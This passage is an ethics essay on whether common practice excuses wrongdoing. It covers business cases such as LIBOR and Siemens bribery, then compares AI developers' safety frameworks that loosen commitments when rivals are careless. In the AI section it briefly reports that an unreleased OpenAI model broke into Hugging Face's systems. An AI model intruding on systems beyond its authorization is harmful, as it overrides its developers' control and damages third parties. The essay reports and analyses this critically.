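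### What the rules of a market can permit

Carr was right that business allows some conduct that would be unkind elsewhere. Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, tries to establish how much of this conduct is allowed, without relying on the idea that everyone has agreed to take part.

Heath starts from the fact that competition hurts competitors. When a gas station cuts its prices, the station across the street loses customers and probably has to cut its own, so both earn less. An owner who asked how he would like it if his neighbor did that to him would never cut prices. Heath thinks the owner is still allowed to, because competition benefits other people. Drivers pay less, and prices come to reflect how scarce things are, which helps people decide what to make and buy.

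This reason for allowing competition also limits it. A figure skater may beat her rival by practicing, but not by having someone attack her knee, as a member of Tonya Harding's entourage did to Nancy Kerrigan in 1994. In business, Heath allows firms to cut prices, change how much they produce and improve their products, but not to profit from what economists call market failures, in which competition stops serving the public. This happens, for example, when a seller knows something important that buyers don't, or when a factory leaves its neighbors to bear the cost of its pollution.

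Heath's account of Hungarian paprika shows what happens when firms ignore the limit. Investigators traced a 1994 outbreak of lead poisoning across Hungary to the spice. Manufacturers had been adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the color. Once some of them did it, others had to do the same to keep their place in the market. The practice became so widespread that officials ordered all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

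A manufacturer who joined in could truthfully have said that everybody did it, and perhaps that he would have lost his business otherwise. But he could never have printed the recipe on the jar. Any tactic that depends on the buyer's ignorance fails the publicity test, because it stops working when the buyer finds out. Heath applies the same test to advertising. He thinks almost all of it is false by everyday standards, but he doesn't mind a claim that misleads nobody about anything important. He objects, however, to a "now fat free" label on a food that never contained fat. Every word may be accurate, but the label works only on buyers who don't know the food was always fat free.

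Heath is stricter than Green or Kavka about firms whose rivals break the rules. He says they should still follow the rules, like an athlete who won't play dirty against a dirty opponent and often loses because of it. A rival's violation may give a firm an excuse for doing the same, but never a justification. This follows from his view of why competition is allowed. The paprika makers were allowed to compete because their rivalry was supposed to give people better or cheaper paprika, and a second firm adding paint to the spice does not serve that purpose.

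But "never" is too strong for the Italian bank. Heath tells managers to respect both the letter and the spirit of the law. The letter required the bank to report its true profits, while the spirit was presumably that it should pay its fair share, and it couldn't do both. If its manager had reported a lower figure and paid the correct tax, he would seem to have had nothing to excuse. Heath concedes that his standards are extremely demanding and that competition would probably keep any company from meeting all of them in the near future.

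Endörfer and Larue (2022) argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even when markets work perfectly. Efficiency here means that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, and a market can meet that standard while leaving some people in a terrible position. A firm that harms them without exploiting any market failure might break none of Heath's rules.

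Heath also relies partly on agreement, though less than Carr does. In his later book *Ethics for Capitalists*, he says that we accept competition, with its inequalities, for the sake of what it produces. Reviewing the book, Pouryousefi (2023) objects that he offers little evidence of this acceptance and should say whose acceptance counts. She notes that Heath could instead defend the rules of the market by their good consequences, whether or not people accept them. A worker who never agreed to the rules might still be better off under them. But she could then ask for evidence that she is, which Carr's executives never thought they owed her.

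### Open wrongs and hidden ones

A practice can be fully public and still be wrong. Kant warned that passing his publicity test doesn't show that an action is right, because someone powerful enough has no need to hide his plans. A factory may pollute a town in plain view if residents can neither stop it nor move away. Companies promoted infant formula openly in the 1970s, and mothers' knowledge that companies advertise didn't help the babies who fell ill. Heath complains that American car makers lobbied against mandatory seat belts and safety glass, which they could hardly have done in secret.

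Publicity is most useful against conduct that works by deceiving people. It is much less useful against conduct that works because the victims have no choice. In those cases, the firm still has to show that the harm it avoids outweighs the harm it does. Announcing its plans gives the victims a warning, which helps if they can act on it.

Secrecy counts against a firm more often than openness counts in its favor. Heath quotes an internal Enron review of a scheme to exploit the rules of California's electricity market by exporting power. The reviewers advised that the strategy "appears not to present any problems, other than a public-relations risk". The risk arose because the exports might have contributed to the power emergency that California had declared the day before. The only drawback the reviewers saw was that people might find out. If they had believed the scheme was a legitimate way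 to compete, they could have prepared to explain it to Californians.

Some firms have better reasons for silence. A small importer may hide a payment because the customs service would punish him for complaining, but still be willing to defend it to other importers or to a court. He may well believe in his defense if he conceals the payment only from people who would retaliate. But if he also hides it from his accountant, his investors and the competitors he says he is matching, he probably doesn't expect any of them to accept that defense.

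Secrecy also weakens the factual claim that everybody does it. If the firms that follow a practice all hide it, a manager can't count them and has to rely on rumor and on the word of officials who want his money. In a later paper that Sherwood quotes, Heath warns that managers easily slip from saying that competitors "were doing it" to saying that they "might have done it".

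## Does common practice reduce the blame for an act that is still wrong?

A manager who can't justify copying his rivals' conduct may still hope people will blame him less for it. He may have learned the practice in his first week at work, or given in to pressure that most people would find hard to resist. These reasons concern the person rather than the act, so two people who did the same thing at the same company may deserve quite different treatment.

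### Failing to see the wrong

Wrongdoing is harder to recognize when nobody nearby treats it as wrong. Suppose a graduate joins a sales team and learns to add an "agent's fee" of 5 percent to every foreign contract. The form has a line for the fee, his supervisor signs the form, and colleagues he respects have added the fee for years. If he believes the fee is an ordinary commission, he is mistaken about the facts, and a reasonable mistake may excuse him completely.

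If he knows that officials get the money but thinks this is an acceptable way to do business, his mistake is moral. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance can excuse anyone. It seems right to blame him less than someone who knew better, as long as he had little chance to learn. But he could have asked why the agent wanted to be paid in a third country, and his ignorance excuses him less the more easily he could have corrected it.

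An employee can't claim leniency for failing to see that a common practice is wrong once he has been warned. A compliance officer's memo is enough warning, and so is a newspaper story about a rival's conviction. Disguising a payment also weakens his claim, because he would have little reason to hide something he thought was innocent. Siekaczek could not have made this claim, because he said that everyone involved at Siemens knew the payments were unlawful.

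### Giving in to pressure

An employee who refuses to go along may lose his job even when his company would easily survive his refusal. Common practice makes this worse. If only one firm in an industry pays bribes, a salesman with scruples can move to a competitor, but if they all do, he may have to leave the trade.

Fear of losing a job seldom excuses an employee altogether, since the law of duress usually requires a threat of force, but it is a common reason for leniency. It is a better reason for a junior clerk with a family to support than for a director with savings and a good reputation. The reason also weakens with time. Someone told on Friday to deliver an envelope on Monday has few choices, while someone who has delivered envelopes for four years could have asked for a transfer, looked for other work or gone to the authorities.

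People who helped create the pressure to break a rule can't use that pressure as an excuse. For example, a sales director may set targets that his staff can meet only by paying bribes, and then need those bribes to meet his own targets. Kavka holds that business leaders have a special responsibility to keep the rules because others imitate them. This implies that a leader who breaks a rule is partly to blame when others follow him, and can't cite their conduct in his own defense.

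### Misjudging a close case

In a footnote, Kavka gives another reason for leniency. He thinks it may be appropriate to excuse an impermissible violation, or punish it less, when the violator had a great deal at stake and the harm to others barely outweighed it.

Suppose a manufacturer will collapse unless it pays a bribe. The collapse would cost forty families their income, but the bribe would do slightly more harm to taxpayers and an honest bidder. Paying is wrong, but a conscientious person could easily make the same mistake. The footnote softens Kavka's strict treatment of doubtful cases, such as Company X and its deceptive advertising. Some managers who go ahead in such cases come close to acting permissibly, so they are natural candidates for an excuse.

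Kavka also requires high stakes, so a close balance between the harm done and the loss avoided isn't enough. The balance is just as close when a manager keeps a small bonus by doing slightly more harm than losing it would have done him, but he could have given up the bonus without much difficulty.

Kavka doesn't discuss whether the violator must have weighed the interests himself, but it seems this should be required. A manufacturer who never considered the taxpayers would have paid even if the harm to them had been ten times greater, so it is only luck that his act was close to permissible.

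Repeating the bribe makes the case less close. After the first bribe, the manufacturer has his contract and some time to look for honest customers, so his survival is less in doubt, and a second bribe would add to the harm. The companies that promoted infant formula could not have used this excuse even at the start, because their case was never close.

### Being punished when others aren't

Someone who complains that he alone was caught is objecting to what the authorities did, and his objection can be justified even if he deserves all the blame he gets. Suppose the police stop one speeding driver while ten others speed past. He is still to blame for speeding, but he has a legitimate grievance if the officers chose him because he had criticized the police chief. He has none if they could stop only a few cars and chose at random or picked the fastest.

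An offender can also have a grievance about the size of the penalty. A judge who adds five years to a trader's sentence to frighten other traders makes one man bear the burden of deterring a whole industry. Authorities who have tolerated a practice for years have also encouraged people to rely on that tolerance. Italian tax inspectors treated a low return as an opening bid, so it would hardly have been fair for them to jail a bank manager for submitting one. It would have been fairer to announce that they would expect accurate returns from the next year, so that nobody was taken by surprise.

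A wrongdoer's complaint that he was punished while others escaped is weak if he was a ringleader or went further than the rest. It also doesn't reduce what he owes his victims. An honest bidder who lost a contract to a bribe has the same claim against the briber whether or not prosecutors catch other bribers.

### A reason that can also be a rationalization

All these reasons depend heavily on the wrongdoer's own account of what he knew and felt, but people also tell themselves "everybody does it" so that they can do what they already want to.

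In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), a paper on juvenile delinquency, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most delinquents don't reject society's rules. Delinquents often feel guilty and admire honest people, so before they can break a rule they have to neutralize it by finding a reason why it doesn't apply this time. Sykes and Matza listed five ways of doing this: the offender may deny that he was responsible, deny that anyone was hurt, claim that the victim deserved it, call his critics hypocrites, or say that he acted out of loyalty to his friends.

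Siekaczek's statement that Siemens had to pay or face ruin combines a denial of responsibility with an appeal to loyalty. Researchers studying white-collar crime later added "everybody does it" to the original list. Much of the evidence comes from explanations offenders gave afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether a rationalization helped someone commit the offence or only helped him live with having done it.

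Anand, Ashforth and Joshi (2005), in *Business as usual*, apply similar ideas to companies. They ask why the fraud at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat, which needed the knowing cooperation of many employees, could get it from caring parents and respected members of their communities. They explain this by saying that employees share rationalizations and teach them to newcomers. A new employee may be rewarded for going along, begin with a trivial irregularity and move on to larger ones, or agree to something improper because it seems the least bad way out of a conflict. In time the corruption becomes part of ordinary procedure, like the line for the agent's fee on the graduate's form.

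This account supports some leniency toward the newcomer, who was introduced to the wrongdoing in small steps, each with a ready-made explanation. It supports much less leniency toward the people who trained him.

A rationalization can be true. A salesman may take comfort in believing that every competitor pays bribes, and he may be right. To judge whether this belief influenced his decision or only served as an excuse, we can ask whether he ever tried to check it, whether he would accept the same explanation from a rival who had bribed a customer away from him, and whether he began to give that explanation before or after the police became involved.

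### Does dishonesty spread?

For *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (2009), Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely gave students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to solve twenty number puzzles, at 50 cents each. When an experimenter checked the answers, students solved about seven. When they could shred their answer sheets and pay themselves, they claimed about twelve. In some sessions an actor posing as a student stood up after a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with all the money. Students who saw this claimed about fifteen, but only about nine if the actor wore a T-shirt from the rival University of Pittsburgh.

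So it mattered who the cheat was. The students may have taken a fellow student's cheating as a sign of how people like them behave, whereas the outsider perhaps reminded them of what they didn't want to be. Managers may likewise pay more attention to competitors they respect than to ones they despise.

The result deserves some caution. In 2021 a journal retracted a different paper on honesty by Gino, Ariely and three others after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over misconduct findings about other papers. Both researchers deny fabricating data.

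Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz found similar evidence in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016). They had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. People claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. This correlation can't prove that the corruption caused the lying, since poverty or weak courts might contribute to both.

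In *Social norms of corruption in the field* (2022), Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether the effect can be reversed. They put up posters in a South African town with the message that fewer people were paying bribes, and had 311 people play a bribery game for real money, some before the posters went up and some while they were on display. With the posters up, players thought bribery was less common and paid fewer bribes, though something else in the town might have changed at the same time. Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer's results in Lagos, reported in *The Curse of Good Intentions* (2022), were less encouraging. Most of the anti-corruption messages they tried failed to reduce bribery in a similar game, and some made people more willing to pay, perhaps because talking about corruption reminds people how much of it there is.

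If dishonesty is contagious, someone surrounded by cheats faced a temptation that others didn't, which is a reason to blame him less, but only a little. Honesty would have cost the students at Carnegie Mellon only a few dollars they hadn't earned. Contagion also means that anyone who cheats in front of others tempts them to cheat, and he is responsible for that harm too.

People also seem to think dishonesty is more common than it is. In *Misperceptions of Social Norms about Tax Compliance* (2005), Michael Wenzel found that Australian taxpayers thought others cared less about honest returns than those others said they did. Some respondents may have exaggerated their own honesty, but a letter correcting this misperception reduced certain deductions that people claimed. The *World Happiness Report* (2025) found that when researchers dropped wallets, far more were returned than people expected.

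Neither study is about managers and their competitors. But managers have similar reasons to overestimate how common bribery is, since they read about bribery scandals and rarely about contracts won honestly. A sincere overestimate may reduce a manager's blame, but only if he had some evidence for it. If he relied on a rumor that suited him, he is also to blame for relying on it.

### Custom in a negligence case

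American courts have long had to decide whether a business that took as much care as everyone else in its trade could still be careless. The best-known answer comes from Hand (1932) in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio broadcasts had forecast strong winds, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios were the masters' private sets, which weren't working.

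The tugs' owner could say that only one other line supplied radios and the rest left it to their crews. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, replied that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that it can never set its own standard of care. Courts must decide what is required, he wrote, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A working radio was cheap and reliable, and nothing else could give the same warning to a tug towing half a mile of barges.

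Lawyers quote that sentence more often than the ones after it, in which Hand found that there was no custom at all, because some tugs had radios and some didn't. He added that when some people in a trade have thought a precaution necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The same reasoning applies to blame, because even one business that takes the precaution shows that the danger was visible and the precaution affordable, which makes it harder for the others to plead ignorance or pressure.

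Courts have applied the principle even against an established professional standard. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people of that age. Custom still counts as evidence in such cases, and Hand thought that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. A firm that did what everyone else did therefore has some evidence that it took reasonable care, but the court may still find it careless.

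These are civil cases about who should pay for a loss, and a doctor who followed his profession's standard in good faith may owe compensation without deserving much blame. In a criminal fraud trial, what the defendant thought matters far more.

### The LIBOR trials

LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was an average of what major banks estimated it would cost them to borrow from each other, and contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on it. Each morning a panel of banks submitted their estimates. The US dollar panel had sixteen banks, and the four highest and four lowest estimates were excluded. Because banks also traded contracts tied to the rate, they could profit by moving their estimates slightly up or down.

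In one 2005 case, a Deutsche Bank supervisor asked for a higher figure, and a colleague submitted 4.295 percent instead of 4.29. The published rate rose from 4.29 to 4.29063 percent. The change was tiny, but it benefited the bank at the expense of the other parties to its trades.

Tom Hayes traded yen contracts in Tokyo for the banks UBS and Citigroup. He admitted asking for submissions that would help his trades, but argued that several figures were often equally good estimates and that he had only asked people to pick the one that suited him. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to 11.

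Hayes also said that other banks did the same, that many people in the market thought it legitimate, and that his employers encouraged it. The trial judge let the jury consider this on only one of the two questions it had to decide. The first was whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of reasonable and honest people, and the judge told the jurors to ignore the standards of bankers, even if every banker found it acceptable. The second was whether Hayes must have realized that honest people would think it dishonest. What other traders did could help him here by suggesting that he hadn't realized this, but not if he knew what honest people would think and felt justified because everyone else did it.

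In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. The court did so because the trial judges had misdirected the juries, not because it accepted that "everybody did it". As Leggatt (2025) explains in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, the judge told Hayes's jury that an estimate influenced by trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be genuine or honest. Whether someone genuinely holds an opinion is a question of fact, which the jury should have decided. Since Hayes admitted asking for helpful figures, the instruction deprived him of his main defense. Palombo's judge made a similar mistake.

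Leggatt adds that there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted either man. He also does not think that a range of defensible figures leaves a bank free to choose the most profitable one. He imagines a teacher who believes an essay deserves between 75 and 80 marks and gives it 80 because the student's parents have promised him money. Nobody would accept the teacher's explanation that 80 was within the range.

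Palombo had better evidence than most that the wrong was hard to see. Nikolaus Bömcke, the EURIBOR code's main author, stated that a bank could choose the higher or lower of two equally appropriate rates for commercial reasons. The courts rejected that reading, but a young trader who reads a rule the way its author does has a much stronger claim to leniency than one who can only point to what his colleagues did.

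Hayes mentioned another practice, "lowballing", in which banks understated their borrowing costs during the financial crisis. If its competitors did this, a bank that reported honestly would have looked as if it were in trouble, so some lowballing may have been defensive in Kavka's sense. Traders' requests for a rate that would make a trade more profitable weren't defensive, because nothing the other banks did forced traders to make them.

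Prosecutors in Britain charged twenty people over the two rates. Juries convicted seven and acquitted eleven, and two pleaded guilty. The indictment against Hayes named 25 alleged conspirators, but he stood trial alone. Only six of the 25, all brokers, faced a trial of their own, and another jury later acquitted them. Given those acquittals and his own 14-year sentence, Hayes might understandably have felt singled out, although the juries heard different evidence.

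In January 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent five more convictions back to the Court of Appeal. It found nothing to distinguish them from the cases of Hayes and Palombo, according to the CCRC's *Bermingham, Colin* (2026). The court quashed all five on October 7, so none of the seven jury convictions remained, the Associated Press reports in *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). Two days later it overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to five years, according to Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026).

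A trader in Hayes's position would now get less help from common practice than Hayes did. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement that a defendant must have realized that honest people would disapprove. Juries now decide what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, then apply the ordinary standard of honesty. The trader can still argue that he thought the people he traded with knew how banks chose their figures, because that is a belief about the facts. But he can no longer escape conviction by showing that his conduct seemed honest to him after so long among people who did the same thing.

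## What have AI developers said about matching rivals' weaker safeguards?

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe what the company might do if a rival released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. They wrote these explanations in advance, whereas most of the people in the earlier cases explained themselves after they were caught.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made competitor-contingent commitments, which are safety commitments whose strength depends on what rival developers do. Anthropic has promised stricter measures in some situations if its rivals are careful, while OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival is careless.

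### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had to wait if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals were doing.

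Anthropic replaced this policy on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current after updating the policy's web page on December 2.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly by arguing that developers face a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all of them do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if that developer had kept going. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

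That admission makes Anthropic's position different from Siekaczek's, because Anthropic was predicting how its rivals would behave, while he believed bribery was already widespread. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, came closer to the "everybody does it" defense when he told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But a rival can move fast without being careless, and the policy's argument depends on rivals having weak safeguards.

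Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the new policy. One was that the tests were ambiguous. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this uncertain persuades few people.

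Another reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to economic growth and competitiveness. The last was that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND on protecting models from theft. The report's highest security standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from the national security community.

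Anthropic had already met a lower standard on its own. In May 2025 it introduced safeguards aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It says the cost was reasonable, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

These three reasons don't by themselves explain why Anthropic should go ahead without the safeguards, since under the old policy a company that couldn't build them had to wait. The collective-action argument gives the remaining reason, which is that the wait might be long and less careful companies might take the lead in the meantime.

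Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. It now publishes one list of measures it plans to take regardless of what others do and a more ambitious one that it recommends to the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

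Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ greatly from its own commitments on models that could replace the few experts able to help a well-funded team develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying threats and share recommendations with policymakers.

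### When Anthropic would wait for safeguards

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which rivals' conduct determines what Anthropic must do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which in practice are those that could automate AI research. A model would qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also qualify if the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, probably in part because of automated research.

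| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do | Would it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, if needed, until it has caught up with them |
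| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for the situation Anthropic fears most, in which it has no clear lead and at least one serious rival has weak safeguards. Neither commitment to delay applies there. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and two of the competitors can make a strong argument that theirs are safe, but the third is careless. Anthropic doesn't have to match the first two, because the third company's carelessness keeps the condition in the second row from being met.

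Anthropic does say a pause remains possible in such cases. Since version 3.1, published in April 2026, its policy has also said that Anthropic may hold back a model in other circumstances. The current text says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic described this addition as mainly a clarification. Both companies have since slowed down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused some training in August. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

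A developer that promises to consider a pause can still decide against one. The commitments in the table are firmer, but Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen. Developers can't easily observe their rivals' progress or security measures, and rivals have reasons to keep both secret.

Anthropic has also set rules for decisions that rely on what rivals do. It uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it uses this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe any benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in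 the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report.

These rules partly resemble Heath's view that firms may cite competition as a defense only if they have lobbied for a better system. Anthropic doesn't have to show that its lobbying was enough, but it has to say what it did, and outsiders can compare its account with its record.

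### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI addressed the problem ten months before Anthropic changed its policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If a model has "High" capability in, for example, cybersecurity or biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of such harm before it releases the model. If the capability is "Critical", it needs such safeguards even during development.

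OpenAI's framework covers cases where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. But it must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

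Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60. OpenAI might argue that anyone it turns away will use the other model, so lowering its own rate to 80 would leave the world about as safe. If that is true, the clause allows the change, since 80 is still better than 60. But if the rival's model is expensive or available in only a few countries, some of the people OpenAI now turns away have nowhere else to go. Relaxing the safeguards would then help them, and the clause wouldn't allow it if the added risk was meaningful. The clause sets no threshold for a meaningful increase.

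The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is weak if the rival's safeguards are weak. If the other model stopped only 20 attempts, OpenAI could meet this requirement by stopping 21. The main constraint would then be the limit on overall risk, which OpenAI itself would estimate.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new text, describes the clause more narrowly than the framework does. It refers to a rival that "releases a high-risk system", whereas the framework also covers a rival that has only developed one. The difference could matter because people who want to misuse AI can't use a model that never leaves a rival's laboratory. It is hard to see how such a model could make OpenAI's safeguards on a public product less useful. OpenAI would also find it much harder to confirm what safeguards the rival was using.

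Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the announcement. Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff that assesses whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of the safeguards other developers use. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this ordinary assessment. It therefore seems possible for the group to find a safeguard sufficient partly because rivals have already made the world more dangerous, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

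The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, although the board may reverse leadership's decisions. Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point because its board and trust must approve any major reliance on marginal risk in advance.

OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and another, Astra, appeared to be reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

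The clause was still in place two weeks later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, applied the framework to Astra and linked to the April 2025 announcement that describes the clause. It concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, so the clause now covered a kind of model that existed.

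### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers used them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise in that passage to announce a decision not to adopt a measure, or to stay more careful than its rivals.

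The most serious risk category in Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, covered models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that was just as useful for the attack, Meta's model might fall outside that category. The category's requirements would then not apply, so Meta wouldn't have to relax them.

A definition of this kind makes the effect of competition harder for outsiders to notice. A company that invokes OpenAI's clause has to say that it has changed its safeguards because of a rival's conduct, while a company that decides its model adds nothing new may have nothing to announce. Comparing a model with what is already available is still a reasonable part of measuring risk, because a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library doesn't make an attack more likely. But when the comparison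 is with a competitor's model, the competitor can make the same comparison in return, and two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that its own adds little to the danger.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some critics of the February 2026 change objected mainly because Anthropic had promised something else, which is a different complaint from saying that its safeguards are too weak. Anthropic could have the best safeguards in the industry and still have wronged people who relied on the old policy. The same complaint would not apply to a developer that never promised to pause, even if its safeguards were much weaker than Anthropic's.

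In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He treats this as a question of trust, asking how far the company broke promises and how far it benefited from people who acted on them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, reacted more harshly in the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. He hadn't, and he asked others to notice that he had been right to call it empty. Another commenter asked where he had said so in advance. By his own account, Yudkowsky wasn't among those with the strongest complaint, the people who believed the promise and made decisions because of it.

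Some people probably did rely on Anthropic's promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say that the promise was one of those practices, but it was among the best-known parts of the company's approach to safety. An engineer may have turned down a better-paid job because of it. Anthropic also hoped from the start that its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones and help shape laws, so it wanted outsiders to take the commitments seriously.

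Anthropic says its safety policy was always open to revision. Its announcement describes the policy as "always planned to be a living document", and a spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* said the company had stated from the beginning that it would need to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more detailed defense that someone at Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

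The earlier versions support this defense up to a point. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government for regulation. An engineer who joined in 2023 because of the policy had therefore accepted a much narrower exception than one who joined in 2025.

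Even the broader exception doesn't quite cover what happened, because it applied once a rival had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, or was about to, and in 2026 Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A critic can therefore accept that the exception was part of the promise and still object that Anthropic dropped the promise before the exception applied. Anthropic could have kept the promise and waited to see whether it needed the exception.

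This leaves the general right to revise the policy, which is a better defense, but the more Anthropic relies on it, the less assurance the original commitment gave the people who trusted it. If a landlord promises not to raise the rent but reserves the right to withdraw the promise at any time, the tenant learns something about the landlord's present intentions but very little about next year's rent. Anthropic can't easily claim credit for making a firm commitment while also saying it was free to end it whenever circumstances changed.

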